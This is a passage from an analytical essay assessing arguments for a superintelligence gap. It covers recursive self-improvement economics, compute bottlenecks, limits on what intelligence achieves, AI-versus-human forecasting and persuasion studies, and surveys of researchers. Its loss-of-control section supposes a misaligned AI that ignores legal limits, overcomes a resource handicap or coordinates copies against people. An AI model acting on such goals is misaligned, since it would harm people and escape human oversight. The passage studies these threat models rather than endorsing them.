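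A 500-fold improvement is large but not absurd. Chan and colleagues cite a study finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model falls ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A substantial part of that fall comes from software, and the rest from better hardware.

### Work that AI cannot do

The model behind *r* treats research as a quantity of labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

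In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to improve in both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks very quickly, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

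Tadepalli's model also gives a more exact version of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do a share *α* of all research tasks, and has unlimited computing power to do them. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and total research can rise to at most

(1 / (1 − *α*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

times what the same people could do alone. The number *σ* measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and *σ* is 0, the limit is tenfold, exactly as Thorstad says. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, it is about 370-fold. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. A bottleneck would therefore stop the acceleration for good only if AI stopped taking over new tasks, or took them over too slowly.

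Tadepalli estimated how fast both kinds of progress have been, using published estimates of efficiency and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He then calculated a return for each, which works like *r* and must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. His estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter just above the threshold. Both ranges of plausible values extend well below 1. When he drew values at random from these ranges, 49 percent of the draws led to a self-sustaining acceleration.

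The 49 percent is not the chance of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, which may be the tightest limit of all. The model's most useful result is how strongly the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. In the fifth of the draws with the slowest progress, the acceleration never happened, while in the fifth with the fastest it happened 85 percent of the time. Nobody has measured this rate well, and existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten, which is the main reason the result is close to 50 percent.

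### Too few computers for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

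If AI systems could do expert research at about the running cost of today's models, computers would become scarce very quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. If the supply of computers for experiments stayed the same, each of the 20 million would have only a tiny fraction of the computing power a human researcher has now.

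Whether this would break the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A hundred cooks sharing one oven might plan better meals and waste less oven time than one cook, but they won't bake a hundred times as many cakes. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power to try to measure how easily AI companies can substitute the first for the second. Chan and colleagues read the available data as showing that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they do. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

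More efficient software would not necessarily let a company run more experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth as much computing power as the training run it is meant to improve. Better software would reduce the computing power needed for both in the same proportion. If the company used the freed computing power to train a larger model, it would need larger experiments too, and could run no more of them than before.

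Some improvements also pay off only on a large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and small gains with little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more computers. If AI progress is anything like this, millions of AI researchers could soon have a pile of excellent ideas that they had no way of using.

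AI might get around the shortage of computing power in several ways. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI might learn to make these predictions more accurate. It might also choose its experiments better, or find improvements that can be proved on paper. Computing power is still the most serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion through software alone, because adding AI researchers makes it scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test how serious the obstacle is by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, and comparing their progress. Using AI workers in place of some human researchers could make the test cheaper.

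### How much AI research AI was doing in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing a large part of the daily work at the companies that build it. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The company also says that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes it with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

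These changes are striking, but the company reported them itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent figure. That figure also measures a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If people used to do that 26 percent and it now took no time, the other 74 percent would still take as long as before, and research would go about 35 percent faster. The true gain could be larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

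Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort devoted to them have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires twice as much research as the last. In their data, a doubling also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So for progress to sustain itself without more people or computers, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

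For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the beginning of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. That would be a gain of only 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

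This conclusion is reasonable but could easily change. One of the estimates they list puts the combined gain from all improvements to AI software at tenfold each year. If that is right and effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 percent, which Anthropic's figure would pass. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point over that stretch would have been about 19 percent.

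Evidence on the quality of AI's research is mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 models. AI systems generally beat people at making a program faster or more accurate, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But AI systems often fail at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot solve some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

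If AI is much better at some parts of the research than others, progress may come in spurts. Suppose a system runs two programs that each account for half of its running cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that program's cost to nothing, the system would still cost half as much to run as before. Progress would then stop until someone improved the other program.

An acceleration might also stay within a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues think this more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest at tasks where it can check results quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Chalmers said his argument needed gains in some abilities to produce gains in others. Better programming would therefore have to make AI better at the other things that matter, and nobody has shown how strongly it would. An AI that was far beyond any human programmer but only about as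 good as a human biologist would not make the gap claim true.

Much like Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues say that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are likely approaching it. Some of them work for companies that would benefit if people believed their technology was about to transform the world. But their paper calls for governments to monitor and restrain those companies, which makes a promotional motive less likely.

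### A vast gap without an explosion

AI could also move far beyond human level without any acceleration. Calculations about a software explosion hold people and computers fixed, but companies keep adding both. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and that staff at the leading companies has been doubling or tripling. More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Even if *r* is well below 1, a growing supply of researchers and computers can keep progress going, as it did in the chip industry for decades.

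Steady progress would open the gap later and give people more time to prepare. But it would have to last long enough, and its inputs can't keep growing at their present rate. A budget that triples every year is about 59,000 times as large after ten years, which no economy could afford unless AI made it grow enormously. Data centres also face local opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues report led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

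Progress would probably slow at some point, and whether AI vastly exceeds human intelligence depends on whether that happens near human level or far beyond it. A lack of money, electricity or public consent could stop progress, but these limits are unrelated to human intelligence, so it would be a coincidence if they stopped AI just as it reached the level of the best humans.

It would be less of a coincidence if a shortage of training data stopped AI near human level, because AI systems have learned mostly from what people have written and from experts who show them how to do a task, and no expert can demonstrate research far beyond human ability. In mathematics and programming, a model can instead learn by checking its own attempts, and there is no obvious reason for this method to stop working at human level. But in biology, checking an attempt may take a months-long experiment that gives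 an unclear answer. If AI levels off near the best humans, it will most likely be in fields like biology.

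## What much greater intelligence could achieve

An AI far more intelligent than the best humans would gain little from its lead on tasks limited by something other than intelligence. For example, being smarter doesn't help someone waiting for a bus arrive any sooner. So the premise that much greater intelligence brings much greater ability to get things done may be true of only some tasks.

### What else can run short

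In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking similar questions about intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Intelligence can't speed up some physical processes, such as the growth of bacteria in a dish, which can take days. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead, such as three stars pulling on one another by gravity. Human institutions cause delays, for instance when the law requires years of clinical trials before doctors can prescribe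 a drug. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible, such as travelling faster than light.

Amodei thinks the laws of physics are the only absolute limits on what intelligence can achieve. Given time, an AI could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. It could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, but it might pick better drugs to test, so that fewer trials failed. He therefore expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less over time.

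He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and a lot more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that a few people make most of these discoveries, and often make several. That is weak evidence, because a first success also brings a scientist money, equipment and good students. Long delays before discoveries are better evidence. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system on which CRISPR is based, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. They may have been waiting partly for other tools, but much of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody had thought of the idea.

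Amodei describes millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter objects that Amodei gives no reason for progress to stop there. The commenter quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because returns to intelligence diminish. His essay is therefore a good argument that many more first-rate scientists would speed up research, but it is much less informative about what a mind far above the best scientists could add.

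### Two limits with numbers

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power barely helps. Suppose a company has to accept or reject each of 40 projects, and their effects on one another are so complicated that the only sure way to find the best combination is to try them all. Each additional project doubles the number of combinations. If 40 projects is the most one computer can handle, a computer a million times as powerful could handle only about 60, since a million is about 2^20, and one a billion times as powerful could handle about 70.

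This matters less because people normally need only a good answer, not the best possible one. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns also becomes enormously harder as the list grows, yet programs have found a route through about 1.9 million towns that is provably less than 0.1% longer than the shortest one. They used clever methods that avoid trying every route, so intelligence can help where raw computing power doesn't.

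A nearly correct guess at a secret key won't decrypt a file, so approximation doesn't help. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities, and a well-chosen key is long enough that no computer could try them all. But a thief can often read an encrypted file by tricking its owner into revealing the password. The limit applies only to guessing the key, and a smarter thief would look for another way to read the file.

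Chaotic systems such as the weather have a similar limit, because small errors in them keep multiplying, as they do each time a pinball hits a disk. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error *e* then becomes

*e* × 2^(*t*/2)

after *t* days. A forecaster who halves the error in her measurements can see two days further ahead. To see ten days further she needs measurements 32 times as accurate, and for 20 days they must be about 1,000 times as accurate. The two-day figure is only an illustration, and the real atmosphere is worse, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

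A superintelligence could make somewhat better forecasts from today's measurements, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. It might not need to, because being unable to predict a system far ahead limits what someone can do with it much less than it first seems to. A farmer with a greenhouse doesn't have to know the date of the first frost, and a pilot reaches her destination by correcting for each gust as it comes.

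### Winning without a knight

Chess shows how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A stronger player can give odds, a handicap such as starting the game without one of her pieces. In January 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 points to 1.5, although he began every game with an advantage such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Since then, versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained to play with a missing piece have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. A knight is worth about three pawns, and a grandmaster who was a knight ahead of another grandmaster would almost always win.

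Odds measure the engine's lead in pieces, which is easier to picture than a difference in ratings. But the handicap an engine can overcome depends on its opponent making mistakes. Against perfect play, an engine that started without a knight would almost certainly lose. People make fewer mistakes when they have more time to think, so the engine can then overcome only a smaller handicap. Even the strongest possible engine would lose to any competent amateur if it had only its king.

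A dangerous AI would probably start with much less money and equipment than the people trying to stop it, like a chess player who starts with fewer pieces. Chess suggests that a large enough lead in skill can overcome a considerable disadvantage, though not an unlimited one. It also suggests that greater intelligence helps most in contests with other people, such as war, business and computer security, because people make mistakes that a better player can exploit. It would help less with growing a cell culture that takes a week, because there is no opponent to make mistakes.

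### Forecasting against trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like chess. In April 2025 they named two tasks at which they thought people were already close to the limit: forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either, and were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They admitted that the predictions were not fully precise, because they had not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. But they made the predictions before the results were known, which makes these the cleanest tests of the premise so far.

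On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Contestants had to predict, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning program, according to Hindustan Times.

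The win only partly meets the terms of the prediction. AI outperformed people at forecasting, and some of the questions were geopolitical. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, and they were not working as a team. The questions also covered only about four months, and luck can heavily affect the result of a single contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had compared AI's earlier successes in such tournaments to exhibition matches.

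In a second competition, in spring 2026, Metaculus, which runs the cup, compared ten of its professional forecasters with ten AI programs on 99 questions. It chose the ten programs from 173 by their results on other questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the programs. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The AI team scored −1.25, where 0 would be a tie, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03.

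Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms of the probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the AI team gave the outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1 percent lower. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the score was −0.26 by the summer season, a difference far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI program in the spring, and four still did in the summer.

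Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far in this comparison, which matches the prediction best. AI has caught up with a team of trained people but not outperformed it. The next few seasons will test their reasoning better. If people are close to the limit set by chance, the two teams should stay roughly level from now on, so a clear AI lead would mean that the professionals were not close to that limit.

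A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues gives some reason to doubt that human forecasters are close to the limit of how well events can be predicted. It found that superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far below the limit, and nobody knows how far below it the superforecasters are.

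The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replies in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The objection is fair, although the company has a commercial reason to make it. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem because both teams answer new questions in the same season.

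It has a different weakness, because professional forecasters use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research and other work, cites an experiment in which 991 people forecast 24 to 28 percent more accurately with the help of an older language model. A tie between AI and people who consult AI is weak evidence about what people could do with the simple tools Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

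This kind of forecasting also does not give anyone much power by itself. A government choosing between two policies needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts think it is still behind the best superforecasters. An AI that was excellent at predicting elections but poor at predicting the effects of its own actions would not be a formidable planner.

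### Persuasion against champions

AI has clearly beaten trained people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human persuader or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned the persuader at random and did not tell participants which they had. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

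The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a £1,000 top prize and bonuses for each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues later invited 43 of them back and coached them for another eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a separate experiment, the opponents were 19 professional canvassers, half of whom had held more than about 10,000 such conversations.

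The table shows how many points the people in each group moved participants' opinions compared with the control group, and how many points further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
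| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were 3.6 points better than the randomly chosen workers, and AI was 4.6 points better than the debaters. So AI's lead over some of the best debaters in the world was larger than their lead over ordinary people.

The reason seems to have been speed. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, this number predicted very well how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were apparently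 bad at telling which claims were false.

This result counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They argued that slowness seldom matters and that people are close to the limit in persuasion, but in these conversations AI moved opinions about 50% further than the debaters did, apparently because the debaters were slower. The result also gives only limited support to Musk's claim. The AI wrote much faster than people, but nothing in the experiment suggests that its arguments were of a kind people could not have made.

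But the first three experiments tested only whether participants changed their opinions, not whether they would act against their interests. The fourth came closer to testing this by letting participants give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation. The AI's opponents were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, participants who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the increase.

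Donating was a real action that cost money, and the canvassers were certainly trained. Yet few people would say that giving a pound to a children's charity is against the giver's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in April 2025 about an earlier test, in which participants could give up £20, and pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. They would therefore not be changing their criteria if they raised it again. The persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, so the experiment did not test teams or people with tools. The prediction about persuasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, is still untested.

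A suitable test would use money that participants had earned and wanted to keep. An AI and a team of experienced salespeople with prepared scripts could each try to persuade them to take a bet that loses on average, with the odds shown on the screen. The researchers could refund every loss afterwards. If the AI succeeded far more often than the salespeople, the prediction would be wrong.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. So one conversation left only a small lasting change, even when AI's lead was large by human standards. An AI could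 talk to millions of people at once and return to each of them every week, but nobody has tested whether the effects would then add up. The participants were also paid to take part and did not know their persuader. Someone who ignores messages from strangers would be much harder to reach.

### From a gap in intelligence to a loss of control

People would lose control of the world to a much smarter machine only if it also had goals that conflict with what people want, some way of acting on the world, and no opponents of similar ability on the human side. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the gap in intelligence would be enough by itself.

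The conflict need not involve hostility. Farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the chimpanzees in it, but they want the land. A machine would be no threat at any level of intelligence if its goals required only what people were happy to give it. Whether developers can reliably build such a machine is a separate question from how large the intelligence gap would be.

People can control what AI has access to, as chimpanzees never could with humans, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what each system may do. But AI is more useful the more it can do, so companies have a reason to loosen the limits. The AI that Amodei hopes for would have internet access, order materials and direct experiments. He also assumes that an AI with good goals would not want to break laws or harm people. Human institutions would then limit well-behaved systems, while a badly behaved one would ignore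 requirements such as clinical trials. Extra intelligence might therefore achieve the most in the systems that people have most reason to fear.

LeCun answers that people would have powerful AI of their own. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the steps in arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. One step in LeCun's argument is that an AI trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. Another is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead. The paper compares him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree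 about matters such as how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

An AI assistant could help with the weakness that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because it could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and their participants could not. It would be much less use against an attack that succeeds before anyone can respond, such as the release of an engineered virus. The assistant would also have to act in its owner's interests. If one company trained the assistant and the AI it was guarding against in the same way, they might share the same faulty goals. Even with a trustworthy assistant, the owner would depend on it entirely.

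Another reply is that humans dominate the Earth through more than individual intelligence. A person alone in a forest without tools would lose a fight with a chimpanzee. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the power of modern humans to knowledge and tools, and the large population that shares them matters too. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were far more intelligent than chimpanzees but changed the planet very little. On this view, one machine far smarter than any person might achieve little without tools and a society to support it, like a modern physicist stranded in the Stone Age.

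The reply is right about humans, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI. AI starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, and developers can copy it as often as their computers allow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that he has "civilizational concerns" about the level of AI he described in an earlier essay, with millions of fast copies that are each somewhat smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. If humans gained control through numbers and shared knowledge, AI could become dangerous without being vastly smarter than anyone. The copies would still have to work together against people, but copies of one model would probably agree on a goal more easily than eight billion people would.

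## Whether researchers have underestimated AI

Of Musk's five premises, only the one about researchers concerns what people think, so surveys and old forecasts can test at least part of it. Researchers can misjudge when AI will reach human level, how soon it will pass particular tests, or how far it will eventually surpass people. In Shanghai, Musk accused them only of misjudging how far AI will surpass people, and a researcher can avoid that mistake while being wrong by decades about when it will reach human level.

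### What researchers said about the gap

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts about the gap in 2012 and 2013, well before Musk's remark. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist one day, then estimate the chance that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30 years.

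The 75 percent figure depends heavily on who answered. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median was 90 percent. Another 29 came from people on a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, who are probably closer to the researchers Musk had in mind. This group's medians were 5 percent for two years and 50 percent for 30 years.

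Answers also varied widely. The standard deviation for the 30-year question was 35 points, and it would have been 29 if the answers had been spread evenly between 0 and 100, so many respondents must have been near one end or the other. Musk's charge could be true of those who gave very low figures even if it isn't true of the typical respondent.

AI Impacts has put a similar question to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its definition of human-level AI is stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which AI Impacts explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper" (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives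 the medians for three rounds of the survey.

| Survey | Answers | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors only | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | about 214 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | about 282 | 10% | 60% |

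In the most recent of these surveys at the time Musk spoke in 2019, the typical researcher thought a vast gap was as likely as not within 30 years of human-level AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers as a group could not imagine such a gap. They doubted that it would open quickly, but Musk had not said that it would.

The AI Impacts question is flawed because it doesn't separate price from performance. A program that translated exactly as well as the best human translator for a thousandth of the price would be vastly cheaper without being any smarter. Some of the 60 percent may therefore reflect a belief in cheaper machines rather than smarter ones. Müller and Bostrom's question mentioned only performance, and the most cited authors still put the probability at 50 percent, so the flaw may not matter much.

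These percentages also assume that human-level AI will arrive. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. Multiplying 50 percent by 60 percent gives a roughly 30 percent chance that machines will be vastly better than people by 2077. The chance could be higher, since this calculation leaves out human-level AI that arrives after 2047.

A better argument for Musk is that researchers can give a number on a form without taking the idea seriously. In 2023, about 55 percent of the 671 researchers who answered the question said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Other respondents judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Nearly a quarter gave it a chance of 20 percent or less.

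Some doubters may not know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025, and only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to adopt the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them. Either way, the finding supports a milder charge than Musk's, because people who have never read an argument may still be able to imagine its conclusion.

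The surveys may also miss the researchers who most doubt that AI will become superhuman. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that features such as where people work did not skew the sample much, but it does not rule out that researchers who thought the questions silly ignored them.

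### When human-level AI would arrive

Researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI have changed much more than their views on the gap between AI and human intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports a survey from late 2019, within months of Musk's remark, in which researchers as a group gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all tasks that people can do.

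AI Impacts' 2016 survey put the year with a 50 percent chance at 2061, and its 2022 survey put it at 2060. The 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, put it at 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a fourth survey, from 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the new date as 2042. It adds that the researchers answered in December 2024 and that AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, so the answers don't reflect anything that happened in between.

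All three revisions were towards earlier dates. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier should do so now, so repeated changes in one direction suggest that the original forecasts were too late. But three changes are not many, and most of the movement came in a single year. Nobody can measure the error yet, because machines still don't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Researchers may have changed their date only slightly between 2016 and 2022, despite AI's obvious progress, because they had expected about that much progress, rather than out of stubbornness. The 2019 survey also included some people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for that change to be statistically significant, but it gives no sign that they were moving toward Musk's view when he spoke.

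These dates depend so much on how the question is worded that none of them is very reliable. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do all tasks and others when machines could do all occupations. An occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks, yet in 2023 the dates for a 50 percent chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 2024 survey had a similar gap, with dates of 2042 and 2098. Even for tasks alone, researchers in 2023 expected a wait of 17 years when they chose a year for a given probability, but 34 years when they chose a probability for a given year.

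Some biases could also make researchers' dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. People who expect little from AI presumably tend to choose other careers. On the other hand, Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Including more of these staff would probably have made the survey's date earlier.

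### How fast AI passed particular tests

The best evidence that researchers underestimated AI comes from their forecasts for particular tasks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The researchers expected that it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years before it could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

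Three years later, OpenAI had published its 722 manuscripts and claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. If even a few of the computer-checked results are good enough for a top journal, the date researchers predicted was about two decades too late, despite the errors and disputes.

Mathematics is one of the fields in which AI has improved fastest, so judging all the forecasts by it would be unfair. Researchers also predicted that it would be 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and that forecast doesn't look too cautious yet. A fair check would count how many of the 39 tasks became possible before their expected dates. If the forecasts were good, about half would come early and half late.

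Experts have also disagreed widely about AI's prospects in mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. If one of the claimed solutions holds up, the first group will have forecast well and the second badly, so saying that experts in general underestimated AI would be unfair to the first group.

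The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. For example, the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was a score of 14 percent, but AI reached 33 percent.

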